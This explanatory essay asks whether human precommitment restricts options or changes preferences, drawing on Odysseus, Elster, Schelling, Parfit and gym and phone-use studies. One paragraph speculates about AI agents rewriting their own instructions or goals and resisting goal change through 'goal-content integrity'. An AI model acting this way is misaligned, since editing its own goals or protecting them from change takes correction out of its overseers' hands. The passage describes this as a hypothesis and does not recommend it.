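# Human self-binding as evidence on changing preferences versus restricting options

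## What is the difference between binding yourself and changing what you want?

Self-binding, or precommitment, is something a person does now to make her later self more likely to do what she now prefers. A worker who expects to spend her whole pay signs up for automatic deposits into a retirement fund that charges for early withdrawal. A smoker who wants to quit flushes her cigarettes down the toilet. Such acts interest economists and philosophers because, on the simplest picture of rational choice, an extra option can never hurt, yet these people deliberately give options up. Others with the same problem try to change what they want, hoping to lose the taste for cigarettes or come to enjoy saving. The two approaches can look alike from outside, since either may end with the person doing what she planned.

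The standard example is Odysseus (Ulysses, in Latin) and the Sirens, from Homer's *Odyssey 12*. The goddess Circe warns Odysseus that no sailor who draws near and hears the Sirens sing ever gets home. On her advice, he plugs his crew's ears with wax and has the men tie him to the mast, with orders to tie him tighter if he begs for release. When he hears the song, he signals with his brows for the men to untie him, and two of them add more rope. They free him once the ship is out of earshot. The ropes limited what Odysseus could do without affecting what he wanted, which the song kept changing for as long as he could hear it. Jon Elster, the social theorist who later sorted self-binding into kinds, named his book *Ulysses and the Sirens* after the episode.

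### Options, preferences and desires about desires

An option is something a person is able to do, even if doing it carries a penalty. A preference is a ranking of options. Someone who prefers tea to coffee takes the tea when both are available at the same price. Option restriction is self-binding that removes, delays or penalises a choice without changing the person's desire for it. Preference change is a change in the ranking itself, which is different from a change in belief. A man who stops ordering a dish because he has learned that it contains peanuts has a new belief about the dish but the same tastes as before.

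People's preferences change throughout the day without their needing to bind themselves. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), the economist Thomas Schelling uses hotel rooms to distinguish ordinary changes of mood from real conflict. A traveller who knows he will want to watch the late movie usually makes sure the room has a television. On another trip, the same traveller knows he will want to watch it but asks for a room without a television, and would even pay extra for one. Schelling sums up the second state of mind as "I now prefer to frustrate my later preferences."

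In that conflict, the traveller's wish to get some sleep is his considered preference, meaning what he wants on calm reflection, and his wish for the movie at eleven o'clock is a momentary desire. Often the considered preference clearly deserves to win. Schelling recalls a film of *Moby Dick* in which Captain Ahab begs three seamen not to hold him down while the blacksmith cauterises the stump of his leg. They hold him, and he shows no sign afterwards of bearing a grudge. But Schelling also noticed that he was a biased judge, because he wrote only when he was awake, so the self that would rather stay in bed never contributed. A girl with anorexia who has trained herself not to eat is also exercising self-command, but few onlookers side with the self that refuses food.

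Some people object to their own desire as well as to acting on it. The usual terms for this come from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire. A second-order volition is narrower: it is the wish that a particular desire be the one that moves a person to act. According to a Pomona College lecturer's notes on the article, Frankfurt illustrated the difference between the last two with a doctor who wants to feel his addicted patients' craving in order to understand them, but does not want to take the drug.

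Odysseus is in much the same position as the doctor. Circe suggested the ropes only in case he wished to listen; wax would have kept him as safe as his crew. He wanted to feel the pull of the song and did not want it to steer the ship, so a cure for the longing would have cost him the experience he was after. Frankfurt's unwilling addict has a different complaint. He takes the drug and wishes that he did not want it. If a friend locks the drug away, the addict's behaviour improves and he still has a craving that he would rather be without. Option restriction gives Odysseus everything he asked for and gives the addict about half. (Frankfurt's "wanton", who has cravings and never considers whether he wants to have them, has no such complaint to begin with.)

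A considered preference need not be a second-order desire. On Sunday a woman may want to exercise on Thursday without caring whether she will feel like it. A desire also doesn't gain authority just by being about another desire, since a person's higher-order desires can conflict too. The philosopher Scanlon observes that over twenty-five years Frankfurt's emphasis moved from how a person's higher-order volitions relate to first-order desires towards which higher-order elements the person identifies with wholeheartedly.

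### Why the plan fails on the day

The most common explanation in economics for why people reverse their plans is present bias, which means giving extra weight to costs and rewards felt now. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) gives the example of choosing in February between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. Nearly everyone would pick the seven hours, but when April 1 came, most would put the work off. *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Laibson, 2010) reports an experiment with real choices, in which 66% of subjects picked a lowbrow film when choosing for the same evening, 37% when choosing for the following Wednesday, and 29% when choosing for the Wednesday after that.

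The usual model is short. A person values a stream of experiences at

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

where u₀ is what she feels now, u₁ what she will feel one period later, and so on. The factor δ is ordinary patience and is usually close to 1. The factor β, when it is below 1, marks down everything that is not happening now, by the same proportion whether it is a day or a year away.

Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, apply the model to exercise. Suppose, for illustration, that a gym visit takes a woman 6 units of effort on the day and brings her 10 units of health later, with δ = 1 and β = 0.5. A week ahead, both the effort and the health are in the future, so the visit is worth 0.5 × (10 − 6) = +2 to her. Staying at home is worth 0, so she plans to go. On the day, the effort counts in full but the health still counts half, so the visit is worth −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1,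 and she stays at home. She has learned nothing during the week that would justify changing her plan, and next week she will plan to go again.

The reversal happens for any cost between 5 and 10. She would make a visit that cost less than 5 without help, and she would never plan one that cost more than 10. The 0.5 is a round number that keeps the arithmetic simple. Laibson and two colleagues estimated β at 0.70, with a standard error of 0.11, from a model of household saving and credit-card debt. At 0.70, this visit is worth +1 on the day, so she would go. She would still plan and then skip visits that cost between 7 and 10.

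A person is sophisticated to the extent that she foresees her own present bias. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that a fully naive person has no reason to bind herself, because she expects to carry out today's plan tomorrow. Gym records suggest that naivety is common. In data that Laibson cites from Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier, members paid about $75 a month and came about four times, or roughly $19 a visit, when they could have paid $10 at the door. Some may have chosen the flat fee on purpose, to make each further visit free, but if so, it was a weak commitment device.

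### Three remedies on the same numbers

The member can sign a commitment contract, under which she forfeits money or access if she misses a stated goal. Going to the gym is still worth −1 on the day, but if she skips, she loses the forfeit, so she will go if the forfeit is above 1 and she feels it at once. A charge on next month's bill would have to exceed 2, because she gives it half weight like everything else in the future. A week ahead, the contract looks attractive because she expects to go and never pay, replacing an evening at home worth 0 with a visit worth +2. But a forfeit that is too small is worse than none. At 0.8 she skips and pays, and someone who only partly recognizes her own weakness could easily set it that low.

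The penalty need not be money. *Commitment Devices* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) distinguishes hard commitments, which carry actual penalties, from soft ones, whose penalties are only psychological. A promise to a friend is soft, and it has the same effect as the contract if the penalty for breaking it is greater than 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) treats physical force, such as the ropes, as a separate strategy, since a penalty gives the later self a reason to cooperate and force takes away the power to refuse. Neither penalties nor force changes the dislike of exercise.

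Suppose that after some months the effort of a visit feels like 4. On the day, the visit is now worth −4 + 5 = +1, and she goes without a contract. Any felt effort below 5 would have the same result, as would a weaker present bias (β above 0.6) or a greater love of being healthy (a benefit above 12) on its own. All of these are changes in the person. If the effort fell to 4 because a gym opened next door, the arithmetic would be the same but her preferences would not have changed, so we cannot tell from the arithmetic alone which kind of change took place.

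She can also use resolve and go simply because she decided to. The visit is still worth −1 to her and staying at home is still worth 0, but she goes anyway. The standard model doesn't allow this, because its agents always choose the option with the higher value. Several philosophers think this is a fault in the model. Michael Bratman holds that there is general rational pressure to stick to a plan that has nothing wrong with it, and that a planner should take into account that she would later regret giving in. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen go further and say that a rational person follows whatever way of deliberating serves her best overall, even when a single step of it does not.

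Gauthier and McClennen's view has an awkward consequence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates with a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A billionaire will pay a million dollars tomorrow morning to anyone who, at midnight tonight, intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that causes a day of painful illness. The money arrives before the time for drinking, so nobody has to drink to get it. They conclude that someone who did well to form the plan should still drink, which many readers find absurd. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that plans are needed in cases of temptation at all. On their view, a person who breaks off from an important memo to browse the web only has to stop browsing in good time, whether or not she fixed the moment beforehand.

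The gym numbers make the line between resolve and preference change look clearer than it is. In later work, Bratman allows that when reason favours the plan and desire does not, there may be rational pressure to change the desire. In the temptation models that Ericson and Laibson describe, which rival the present-bias model, a person may go to the gym every time and still suffer from having to turn down a nap. She would pay to have the nap removed from her options, though she never chooses it. A person with present bias alone would pay only for a restriction that changed what she did.

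Resolve can also run out. Later in the same book of the *Odyssey*, the crew swear an oath not to touch the sun god's cattle. They keep it while the grain and wine last, but after a month of contrary winds they are living on whatever fish and birds they can catch, and they slaughter the best of the herd.

### When the penalty ends

Three hypothetical gym members, Ruth, Omar and Lena, sign the same contract, under which they immediately forfeit 2 for every missed visit. All three attend every time. The table compares the value of going with the value of skipping on the day of the visit.

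| Member | What would get them there | Under the contract | After it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Only the forfeit | −1 against −2: goes | −1 against 0: stops |
| Omar | Effort has come to feel like 4 | +1 against −2: goes | +1 against 0: keeps going |
| Lena | Resolve | −1 against −2: goes | −1 against 0: goes while her resolve holds |

Nobody could tell Ruth, Omar and Lena apart by their attendance while the contract was running. The natural check is a persistence test, in which the penalty, payment or restriction is withdrawn to see whether the behaviour continues. Ruth stops attending straight away, but Omar and Lena both continue, at least for a while, so continued attendance is weaker evidence of a changed desire than it first appears.

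Artificial agents, meaning software systems that pursue goals over many steps, might one day use either route on themselves. An agent that expected to drift from its task could give up a password or place funds where its later self could not reach them. It could also try to change its goals by rewriting its standing instructions or retraining itself. People find this second route slow and uncertain because they cannot edit their tastes directly, but a program might be able to do it as quickly as the first. Some agents might still refuse to change their goals because of goal-content integrity, the tendency of a goal-directed agent to protect its present final goals (the things it pursues for their own sake) from change. Anyone relying on such an agent would need to know which route it had taken before handing the password back, because an agent that had only locked itself out would be in Ruth's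 position.

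## How did Jon Elster's account of self-binding treat preference change?

Much of the later debate about self-binding starts from two books by Jon Elster. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), he set out the conditions an act must meet to count as self-binding, with almost no reference to what the person wants. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he reorganized the subject, treating preference change both as something people bind themselves against and as one of the ways they bind themselves.

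### The conditions of 1979

A smoker who wants to quit can illustrate Elster's five conditions for self-binding. First, the smoker must act now to make a later decision more likely. Throwing away the pack counts, but forgetting it at home doesn't, even if he smokes less that day. Second, if the act changes his later options, the new set must not contain all of the old one. This excludes ordinary saving, where a person gives something up now to have more to choose from later. Third, the act must start some causal process in the external world. Fourth, it must meet less resistance than the later act would have met without it, since otherwise a smoker too weak to quit later would also be too weak to bind himself now. Fifth, it must be something he does, not an omission.

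Elster's requirement of an external process excluded what he called decisions to decide, in which the smoker simply steels himself. He thought this usually achieves little, though he didn't think it always fails, and a man whose resolutions have collapsed ten times has good reason to expect the eleventh to collapse too.

The philosopher Bruno Verbeek (2007) gives a shorter version in *Rational Self-Commitment*. An agent binds herself if she acts now so that she will later have only some of the options she would otherwise have had, and if binding herself is easier than doing the right thing later without it. Fines fit this definition as well as locks do. A gym contract with a forfeit removes the option of skipping a visit without paying, and it adds no option, because the member could always have skipped and thrown some money away.

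If self-binding simply means restricting one's options, a preference change can never qualify, because it leaves the options unchanged. Elster's own conditions are looser and require only that the options not grow, so a person who sets up an outside process that will change his preferences could still be binding himself.

### Pascal's masses and Descartes's forest

Blaise Pascal recommended such a process. His wager, in the *Pensées*, ends with advice for a reader who accepts that betting on God is prudent but still can't believe. Pascal tells him to weaken his passions instead of collecting more proofs, and to behave as believers do, taking holy water and having masses said, until belief comes. Elster agreed that belief doesn't come on command. According to Mongin's *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy* (1991), Elster considered it logically impossible to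 will oneself to believe, just as it is to will oneself to be spontaneous. But a person can decide to go to church and let the practice change what he believes.

A convert who remembers that he followed Pascal's method and went to mass in order to become convinced has a reason to distrust his conviction, whereas Odysseus could remember his whole plan after the song ended and think no worse of it. Pascal's method is also slower. The unbeliever has to go to church every Sunday while he still has his old passions, but Odysseus only had to give one order before he came within earshot of the Sirens.

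René Descartes relied less on outside help. In the *Discourse on Method* he resolved to follow even doubtful opinions, once he had settled on them, as constantly as if they were certain. He compared himself to a traveller lost in a forest, who does best to keep walking in one direction. Mongin reports that Elster weighed three interpretations of this maxim. On the plainest interpretation, the maxim is a case of resolve, since neither the paths nor the traveller's wishes change. Descartes's next maxim was to change his desires rather than the order of the world, which is preference change without an external device.

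People often adjust their preferences to fit their options without meaning to. In La Fontaine's version of the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes says they are too green. Elster called such preferences adaptive and wrote *Sour Grapes* (1983) partly about them. He judged desires by their autonomy, which meant roughly whether they came about in the right way. Someone who deliberately trains himself out of a hopeless wish has a better claim to autonomy than the fox, even if both look equally content without the grapes.

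### Reasons and devices

In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* (2000) to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster describes the main idea of his new analysis as a distinction between reasons and devices for precommitment. A reason is whatever the person fears will go wrong, and a device is a means of preventing it. In the first chapter, *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), he says people guard against passion, preference change and two kinds of time-inconsistency. One is the present bias that keeps the gym member at home. The other arises between people, when a threat or promise that was worth making is no longer worth carrying out. The devices include removing options, attaching penalties to them, delaying them, and keeping oneself ignorant of them.

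Seneca's *On Anger* contains an early example of chosen ignorance. After winning the civil war, Julius Caesar found letters to his rival Pompey from men who had apparently taken the other side or stayed neutral. He burned them because he preferred not to learn whom he had reason to be angry with.

Passion and preference change each belong on both of Elster's lists, as the table shows. Its examples are illustrations.

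| | As a reason for binding oneself | As a device |
|---|---|---|
| Passion | A man with a temper leaves his gun with a neighbour | A seller works himself into a rage so that he won't accept a low price |
| Preference change | A young radical expects to grow conservative and gives his money away now | A smoker trains himself to find the smell of smoke disgusting |
| Time-inconsistency | A woman expects to skip the gym on Thursday | Not a device |
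| Fewer options, added costs, delay, ignorance | Not a reason | Ropes, forfeits, waiting periods, burned letters |

Elster's example of the overlap is anger, which people guard against but also commit themselves to when they want to get their way. While his anger lasts, the seller really would rather lose the sale than take the low price. Using passion as a device therefore changes preferences temporarily, whereas the smoker is attempting a lasting change.

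Separating the reasons for self-binding from the devices used also allows for cases in which a person uses one preference change to prevent another. The young radical could move in with other radicals so that his convictions harden before he has any money to lose, without restricting any of his options. If the plan worked, he would never become a conservative who objected to it, whereas if he gave the money away now, he might later become a conservative who resented having done so.

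### The Russian nobleman

The best-known case of self-binding against a preference change comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young nineteenth-century Russian will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist who intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He also asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist and of her husband as only his later self.

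The document only restricts his options, since it does nothing to keep him a socialist. The danger also differs from the Sirens' song, which lasted only while the ship was within earshot. At fifty, the landowner may ask his wife for her consent calmly, after years of thought, and go on wanting the land until he dies.

The article *Parfit and the Russians* presents the case as an example of how Parfit's account of personal identity affects the concept of promising. On that account, what matters in a person's survival is a set of psychological connections that can weaken over time, so the wife may feel that she has obligations to two different people. Normally the person who receives a promise can release the one who made it, but if she made her promise to the young man, the landowner may be unable to release her.

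Schelling had asked the same question in his lectures of 1982. Suppose someone has us promise to frustrate him later, even if he tries to release us from the promise. When he does try to release us, must we still keep it, and may we? The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay with the same title as Elster's book, asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thought that helpers of this kind posed a problem for Elster's conditions. A drinker who gives a friend his car keys is relying on the friend's judgement when he asks for them back, and a judgement is not a causal mechanism. Unlike a rope, the nobleman's wife can listen to her husband's reasons, which makes her less reliable as a binding device but perhaps better.

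Schelling preferred to say only that people act as if two selves took turns in command. American law mostly does not favor one self over the other. Schelling points out, for example, that nobody can enter a weight-loss camp and legally require the management to hold him when he asks to leave.

In a footnote, Schelling reports Elster's proposal for identifying the authentic self. Typically only one of the selves plans ahead and tries to constrain the other, while the other cares only about the present episode, and Elster took this asymmetry as a basis for siding with the planner. This works well for a smoker, whose craving self doesn't plan ahead. It fails for the nobleman because the landowner he becomes can plan as far ahead as the young man could and can spend years looking for a flaw in the document, so the young man's only advantage is that he came first.

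Schelling came to distrust later gratitude as evidence, although it looks like a fairer test and makes Captain Ahab's case seem easy. He imagined thanking the men who had held him down, then hearing that his other leg was infected and needed the same treatment. He might want to withdraw his thanks for fear that they would do it again. He concluded that weighing an hour of agony against a life is like comparing the welfare of two different people, and that he was only taking sides when he favored the Ahab who wants to live.

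Gratitude is even weaker evidence that a method was justified when the method works by changing what the person wants. Elster made this point about bringing up children in *Ulysses and the Sirens*. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin had suggested that parents may justify their interventions by the child's eventually coming to see that they were right. Elster replied that almost any scheme of education could be extended until it produced its own justification. The same applies to adults. If the young nobleman could take a drug that kept him a socialist for life, at fifty he would approve of having taken it, but this would show only that the drug had worked.

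Ordinary choice theory doesn't settle the question either. Mongin explains that Elster separated a "thin" theory of rationality, which requires only that a person's beliefs and desires be consistent, from a "broad" theory, which also requires that they be reasonable ones to have. The young man and the landowner can both be consistent. On the broad theory, a great deal depends on how the change came about. Mongin discusses a farmer who once worked in the city and goes back nostalgically to the country. Habit may have hooked him on country life, or he may know something about both lives that his neighbours don't. Similarly, the landowner may have learned how estates and villages work, or comfort may have worn away his conscience. At twenty, the young man can't tell which will happen.

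Readers can check their reaction to Parfit's case by reversing the politics. A young landlord might expect to become generous in middle age and sign a document that will keep the land from the peasants whatever he later wishes. Readers who sided with Parfit's young man will probably side with this man's older self. This suggests that they were judging the ideals rather than the right of an earlier self to bind a later one.

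### Does deciding count for anything?

Verbeek retells the Homeric story with Ulysses as an office worker walking home past a bar called the Sirens. Ulysses would rather have dinner with Penelope and a good night's sleep, but he expects to prefer the bar once his friends call out to him. In the version that interests Verbeek, his preferences shift without any lapse of reason. Elster's remedy is to take another route home. Verbeek objects that this gives the decision to go home no weight of its own. Nobody would be surprised if Ulysses waved to his friends and walked on, and doing so would be sensible partly because he had decided to.

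Verbeek traces Elster's view to a definition of preference. If preferring dinner to the bar just means choosing dinner when both are on offer, nobody can choose against his preference, and only a changed set of options can get Ulysses home. Scott Shapiro tried to give decisions a role within this framework by arguing that a genuine decision itself removes the other option. Verbeek objects that such decisions would be a miracle cure for weakness of will. He adds that we could not blame a man who ended up in the bar, since he could never really have decided to go home.

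Verbeek's own account builds on Bratman's work on plans. We decide in advance because we are short of time and prone to last-minute mistakes, and a plan helps with neither if we keep reconsidering it. Ulysses can still walk into the bar, but he foresaw the shift in his preferences when he made the plan, so the shift is not new information and gives him no reason to reconsider.

Critics call this bootstrapping, objecting that people shouldn't be able to create reasons just by deciding. Verbeek accepts that they can, and he defends the idea with the example of a mother who has one treat and two equally deserving children. She decides to toss a coin and give the treat to Peter if it lands heads and to Jane if it lands tails. When it lands tails, giving the treat to Peter would be unfair because of what she decided before the toss.

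His account also implies that some people should not bind themselves. Mark is eleven, finds girls repulsive, and expects to become infatuated with them, as he has seen slightly older boys do. Verbeek thinks Mark should do nothing, because he has no reason to think his judgement will be worse at sixteen, and what is good for a boy of eleven is not always good for one of sixteen. Ulysses, by contrast, should make a plan because he distrusts his later judgement. Someone who expects to be unable to follow a good plan should use a commitment device.

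Mark's case is simpler than the Russian nobleman's because only Mark's own interests are at stake. The young nobleman was thinking of the peasants, whose need for land does not lessen as he ages. Even if land is good for a man of fifty as girls are for a boy of sixteen, that concerns only what is good for him, which was not his question.

Chrisoula Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, also treats preferences as comparative evaluations that a person's choices need not match. In one of her examples, a woman wants a comfortable retirement, but at every payday she would rather leave the saving to her future selves, since one month's contribution makes hardly any difference. If she always reasons this way, she ends up with no savings, which she likes less than having saved a little every month. Automatic deposits would solve the problem, but suitable devices are not always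 easy to find, and a procrastinator may put off setting one up. Andreou therefore denies that people who fail to use a device must never have cared about the goal. She also argues that if a rational person can stick to a plan against her current preferences, paying to penalise or remove the alternatives may be "a needlessly roundabout route". On that view, people might need devices only to make up for irrational irresoluteness.

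Elster could accept much of this. In 1979 he wrote that Ulysses was not fully rational, since a rational creature would not need ropes, and described his predicament as "being weak and knowing it". He was not writing about Andreou's perfectly resolute agent. Verbeek also allows for devices when a person can't rely on acting as she decided. They could still disagree about how many people are in that position and how often, and evidence about what people do after making resolutions can settle more of that than a definition can. Elster could also point to his requirement that binding be easier than the act it secures. A person who, like Ulysses, doubts he will have the strength to walk past the bar can choose another street in advance, which takes very little.

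Elster would do better not to rely on the definition of preference that Verbeek criticises, because it rules out resolve merely by the meaning of a word. He doesn't need it to argue for self-binding devices, since people's poor record of keeping resolutions is reason enough to use them.

The nobleman's case also strengthens Elster's position. Verbeek discusses Govert den Hartogh's proposal that a past decision has authority in the way a doctor does. We follow a doctor's orders because she is better placed to judge, and they lose their force when we have reason to doubt that. The tired Ulysses outside the bar may well defer to his earlier self who left the office. But the nobleman, once he is a landowner, has thirty more years of experience than his young socialist self and no obvious reason to defer to him. Resolve needs the later self's cooperation, and someone who expects a lasting change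 in his values, rather than a temporary lapse in judgement, can't count on it, so the young nobleman is right to want a document and a wife who keeps her word.

In *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (2003), Elster re-examined ambiguities in the concept of precommitment. He distinguished strategic from non-strategic precommitment. A general with no weakness of will to fear may still burn the bridge behind his army to show the enemy that he can't retreat, whereas a smoker who throws away his cigarettes is trying to restrain only himself. Elster also discussed the traditional claim that people precommit when calm to prevent decisions they would later make in passion. Odysseus fits this claim, but Schelling gives examples of the reverse, such as a man who enlists in a fit of patriotism after an inspiring film and is still bound by that decision once he has calmed down.

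The young nobleman could be such a case if he drew up his document in the week after a stirring speech. Schelling notes that legislatures guard against haste by requiring two readings of a bill. Delay is one of Elster's devices, and people can apply it to the binding itself. If the document took effect only after the young man had signed it again a year later, he would be less likely to lose the estate because of a passing enthusiasm.

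## How can one tell a changed desire from a restricted option?

When the Russian nobleman's estates pass to the peasants, the transfer alone does not show whether he still wants to give them away or is bound by the document he signed as a young man. His neighbours could settle the matter by reading the document, but most changes in behaviour leave no such record. Rosenberg (2009), in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics*, notes that tastes determine choices only together with expectations. Choices also depend on the available options, so a new choice can come from a change in tastes, expectations or options.

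Even a simple change of mind is hard to interpret. Suppose a woman orders a salad on Monday for Thursday's lunch, then asks for a burger on Thursday. She may have given in to temptation, but *Time Preferences*, a set of Columbia University lecture notes, suggests that she may just have had a salad. If that were the only reason for switching, people would switch towards the salad about as often as away from it. The notes cite an experiment with thirsty subjects in which the switching was lopsided. When offered juice now or twice as much in five minutes, 60% took the juice now. When both options were delayed by 20 minutes, only 30% took the smaller drink.

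When people change their choices mostly in one direction, that doesn't prove they were tempted. Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, study experiments in which people choose in advance and then choose again after they may have learned something. They assume single-peaked preferences, meaning that each person has one favourite option and likes the others less the further they are from it. Under that assumption, the choices rule out preferences that are consistent over time only if the later ranking of some pair of options always reverses the earlier one.

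Suppose, for example, that four Thursdays in five, the woman feels well and likes the burger better by 1. On the fifth, her stomach is upset and the burger is worse for her by 10. On Monday she doesn't know which kind of Thursday is coming, so she orders the salad, which is better on average by (10 − 4) ÷ 5 = 1.2. She then switches to the burger four weeks in five without contradicting herself. Strack and Taubinsky show that researchers can still detect inconsistency when preferences can be "priced out", which roughly means expressed in money. If the woman would pay $1.20 on Monday to have the salad instead of the burger, her offers on Thursdays should also average $1.20. If they average much less, upset stomachs can't be the whole explanation.

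### Are tastes fixed?

Some economists have argued that wants hardly change. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will be there next year and are the same for everyone. They admitted that they couldn't prove this directly and asked readers to judge it by its usefulness. In their view, economists who assume constant tastes have to keep looking for differences in prices or incomes to explain a change in behaviour, instead of stopping at a change in taste.

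They redefined what people want. In their theory, households want things that they produce for themselves out of market goods, time and skill, such as the appreciation of music, rather than the goods themselves. Suppose a trained listener gets as much from twenty minutes of a string quartet as a beginner gets from an hour. Training has cut the time she needs for the same enjoyment by two-thirds, so she chooses to enjoy more music, although her taste for it is the same as before.

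Heroin works the other way round in Stigler and Becker's account. If the first dose produces 10 units of euphoria but a dose after a year produces only 4, a user who won't settle for much less than 8 takes two doses. His consumption has doubled and his euphoria has fallen, but he wants euphoria as much as he did on the first day. They concluded that addiction results from an insistent demand for euphoria rather than causing that demand.

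On Stigler and Becker's account, Omar, the gym member whose effort fell from 6 to 4, has acquired a skill. He values comfort and health as he always did, but now gives up less comfort for the sake of his health.

On the rival view, a preference is a state of mind that causes choices. Some preferences depend on others and shift with beliefs, as when the man learned that his usual dish contained peanuts. But a preference that doesn't depend on any other can also change, without the person learning anything new about her options. *A model of non-informational preference change* (Dietrich and List, 2011) describes each alternative by its position on many dimensions, only some of which motivate the person at a given time. For example, a father may always have known that smoke gets into children's clothes but begin to care about it when his daughter is born. Richard Bradley's *Becker's thesis and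 three models of preference change* compares a model in which only information changes, one in which prior beliefs can change too, and one that also lets desires change.

Stigler and Becker could reply that the father always wanted to be a good parent and that smoking now interferes with that. But their claim that underlying wants stay constant is very hard to refute, because a theorist who is free to choose which want counts as underlying can nearly always find one that hasn't changed. The claim is also somewhat implausible for drugs, since heroin acts on the brain and a person's wants presumably depend on the state of his brain.

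Stigler and Becker wrote that a heroin user who accurately foresaw the consequences would be worse off if someone prevented him from using it. A user who foresees the consequences and still asks to be kept from using it doesn't fit their theory. Present bias doesn't fit it either because, as they noted, consistently assuming stable preferences implies no time preference at all. Self-binding therefore counts against the strict version of their theory, though it doesn't show that anyone's tastes have changed. According to Hargreaves Heap's *What to Do about Preference Change?* (2024), economics has still largely ignored preference change.

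A person deciding whether to cancel her gym contract can ignore much of this debate. She needs to know whether she will still struggle to make herself exercise, whatever economists call the change. She also needs to know whether the change is in her or in her circumstances. If exercising became easier because a gym opened next door, it could become harder again if that gym closed.

### Four tests

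One test is whether the new behavior persists after the restriction ends. Researchers can also ask what a person would pay to stay bound, whether she still feels the craving (or, at the gym, the reluctance), and whether she endorses the change afterwards. The table applies these tests to the three gym members from earlier, who all made every visit while their contracts ran.

| Test | Ruth (went only because of the forfeit) | Omar (effort now feels like 4) | Lena (went by resolve) |
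|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps going when the contract ends? | No | Yes | Yes, while her resolve holds |
| Value of renewing it, a week ahead | 2 a visit | 0 | 0, if she trusts herself |
| Reluctance on the day? | Yes | Much less | Yes |
| Glad to have gone? | Probably | Probably | Probably |

Omar and Lena differ only in the reluctance they report. In practice, each of the four answers can also mislead.

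Someone may keep up a behavior after a restriction ends because she learned something during it, such as which class she enjoys, or because her circumstances changed. A man who stays off a social network for a month may find that his friends have stopped writing to him there, so he has less reason to go back, even if he would still love to hear from them. A relapse isn't conclusive either, since a desire can weaken for a while and then recover.

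If someone offers to pay for a restriction, that is good evidence that she still expects temptation and that the restriction hasn't cured her. An offer of nothing is harder to interpret, because if Ruth is naive about her temptation, she will offer as little as Omar does. People also make mistakes when they value restrictions. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered commitment contracts for gym attendance in an experiment with 1,248 people. Many accepted, but some of the acceptances were due to noisy valuations and incorrect beliefs.

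Reports of craving are the closest thing to a direct measure of desire, but they depend on when someone asks. Odysseus had no longing for the Sirens before he heard them, and a smoker may not think about cigarettes until he passes the shop where he used to buy them. People may also tell researchers what they think the researchers hope to hear. Many questionnaires also combine craving and behavior in one score, so a person's score improves as soon as something stops her from acting on a craving, even if the craving is just as strong.

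Whether people endorse a method is the least useful sign of whether it changed their desires or restricted their options. Odysseus was presumably glad of the ropes, which changed none of his desires. A method that does change desires may also cause people to approve of it, as Elster pointed out about schemes of education. Asking people beforehand what they would like to want helps, because the method can't have influenced an answer they gave before it began.

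### Payments and time limits for the same apps

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a 2020 experiment that tried both kinds of technique on the same behaviour. The researchers recruited American adults with Android phones through Facebook and Instagram advertisements and analysed the 1,933 who stayed to the end. Phone Dashboard, an app commissioned for the study, checked every five seconds which program was on the screen. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, on which the average participant spent 153 minutes a day at the start.

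A computer assigned a quarter of the participants to a payment scheme. They could earn $50 for each hour that their average daily use over three weeks fell below a benchmark, up to $150, or about $2.50 for every hour not spent on the apps. Independently, the computer let 60% of participants set daily time limits for each app if they wished. Phone Dashboard closed an app when its limit ran out. Depending on their assigned version, users could extend the time immediately, after a wait of two, five or twenty minutes, or not at all.

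The payments reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. The paid group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the unpaid group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. The time limits reduced use by an average of 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. Of the people who could set limits, 89% set ones tight enough to bind at some point, and 78% still had such limits in the last three weeks.

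The experiment tested only the payments for effects that lasted after they ended. Participants kept the limits until the study ended, so we can't tell what they would have done without them. On average, they would have given up $4.20 to keep the limits for three more weeks, and 58% would have given up something. Both this and their keeping the limits suggest that they expected to need them. Allcott and colleagues doubted that the offers were just noise, because people kept the limits for weeks and those who valued them more also reported more signs of addiction.

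The researchers also used the payments to measure how much money commitment was worth to people. Before assigning the payments, they had everyone choose between the payment scheme and fixed sums of money. Someone with no self-control problem has little reason to prefer the scheme to a sum equal to what she expects to earn from it, since the sum comes with no pressure to use the phone less. Yet 24% said they valued the scheme more highly because they wanted an incentive to use their phones less.

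People also shifted their time differently under the two treatments. About 12 of the minutes saved by the limits went to other apps on the same phone, where people were less likely to have set limits. The payments caused no detectable shift to other apps, and the paid group even reported spending less time on the six apps on other devices. This is what one would expect if the limits restricted access without changing the desire for distraction. But Allcott and colleagues left the difference for later work to explain, and it was measured while the payments were still running.

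Both treatments improved answers to a 16-question addiction scale and a shorter text-message version, by 0.08 to 0.16 standard deviations. People reported less difficulty putting the phone down, which is close to reporting less craving, but they also reported losing less sleep, which might happen to anyone who used the phone less. The answers could also change without much change in behaviour. Shortly before the payments began, the paid group reported more addiction than the others, perhaps because they had hoped to cut down early and had failed.

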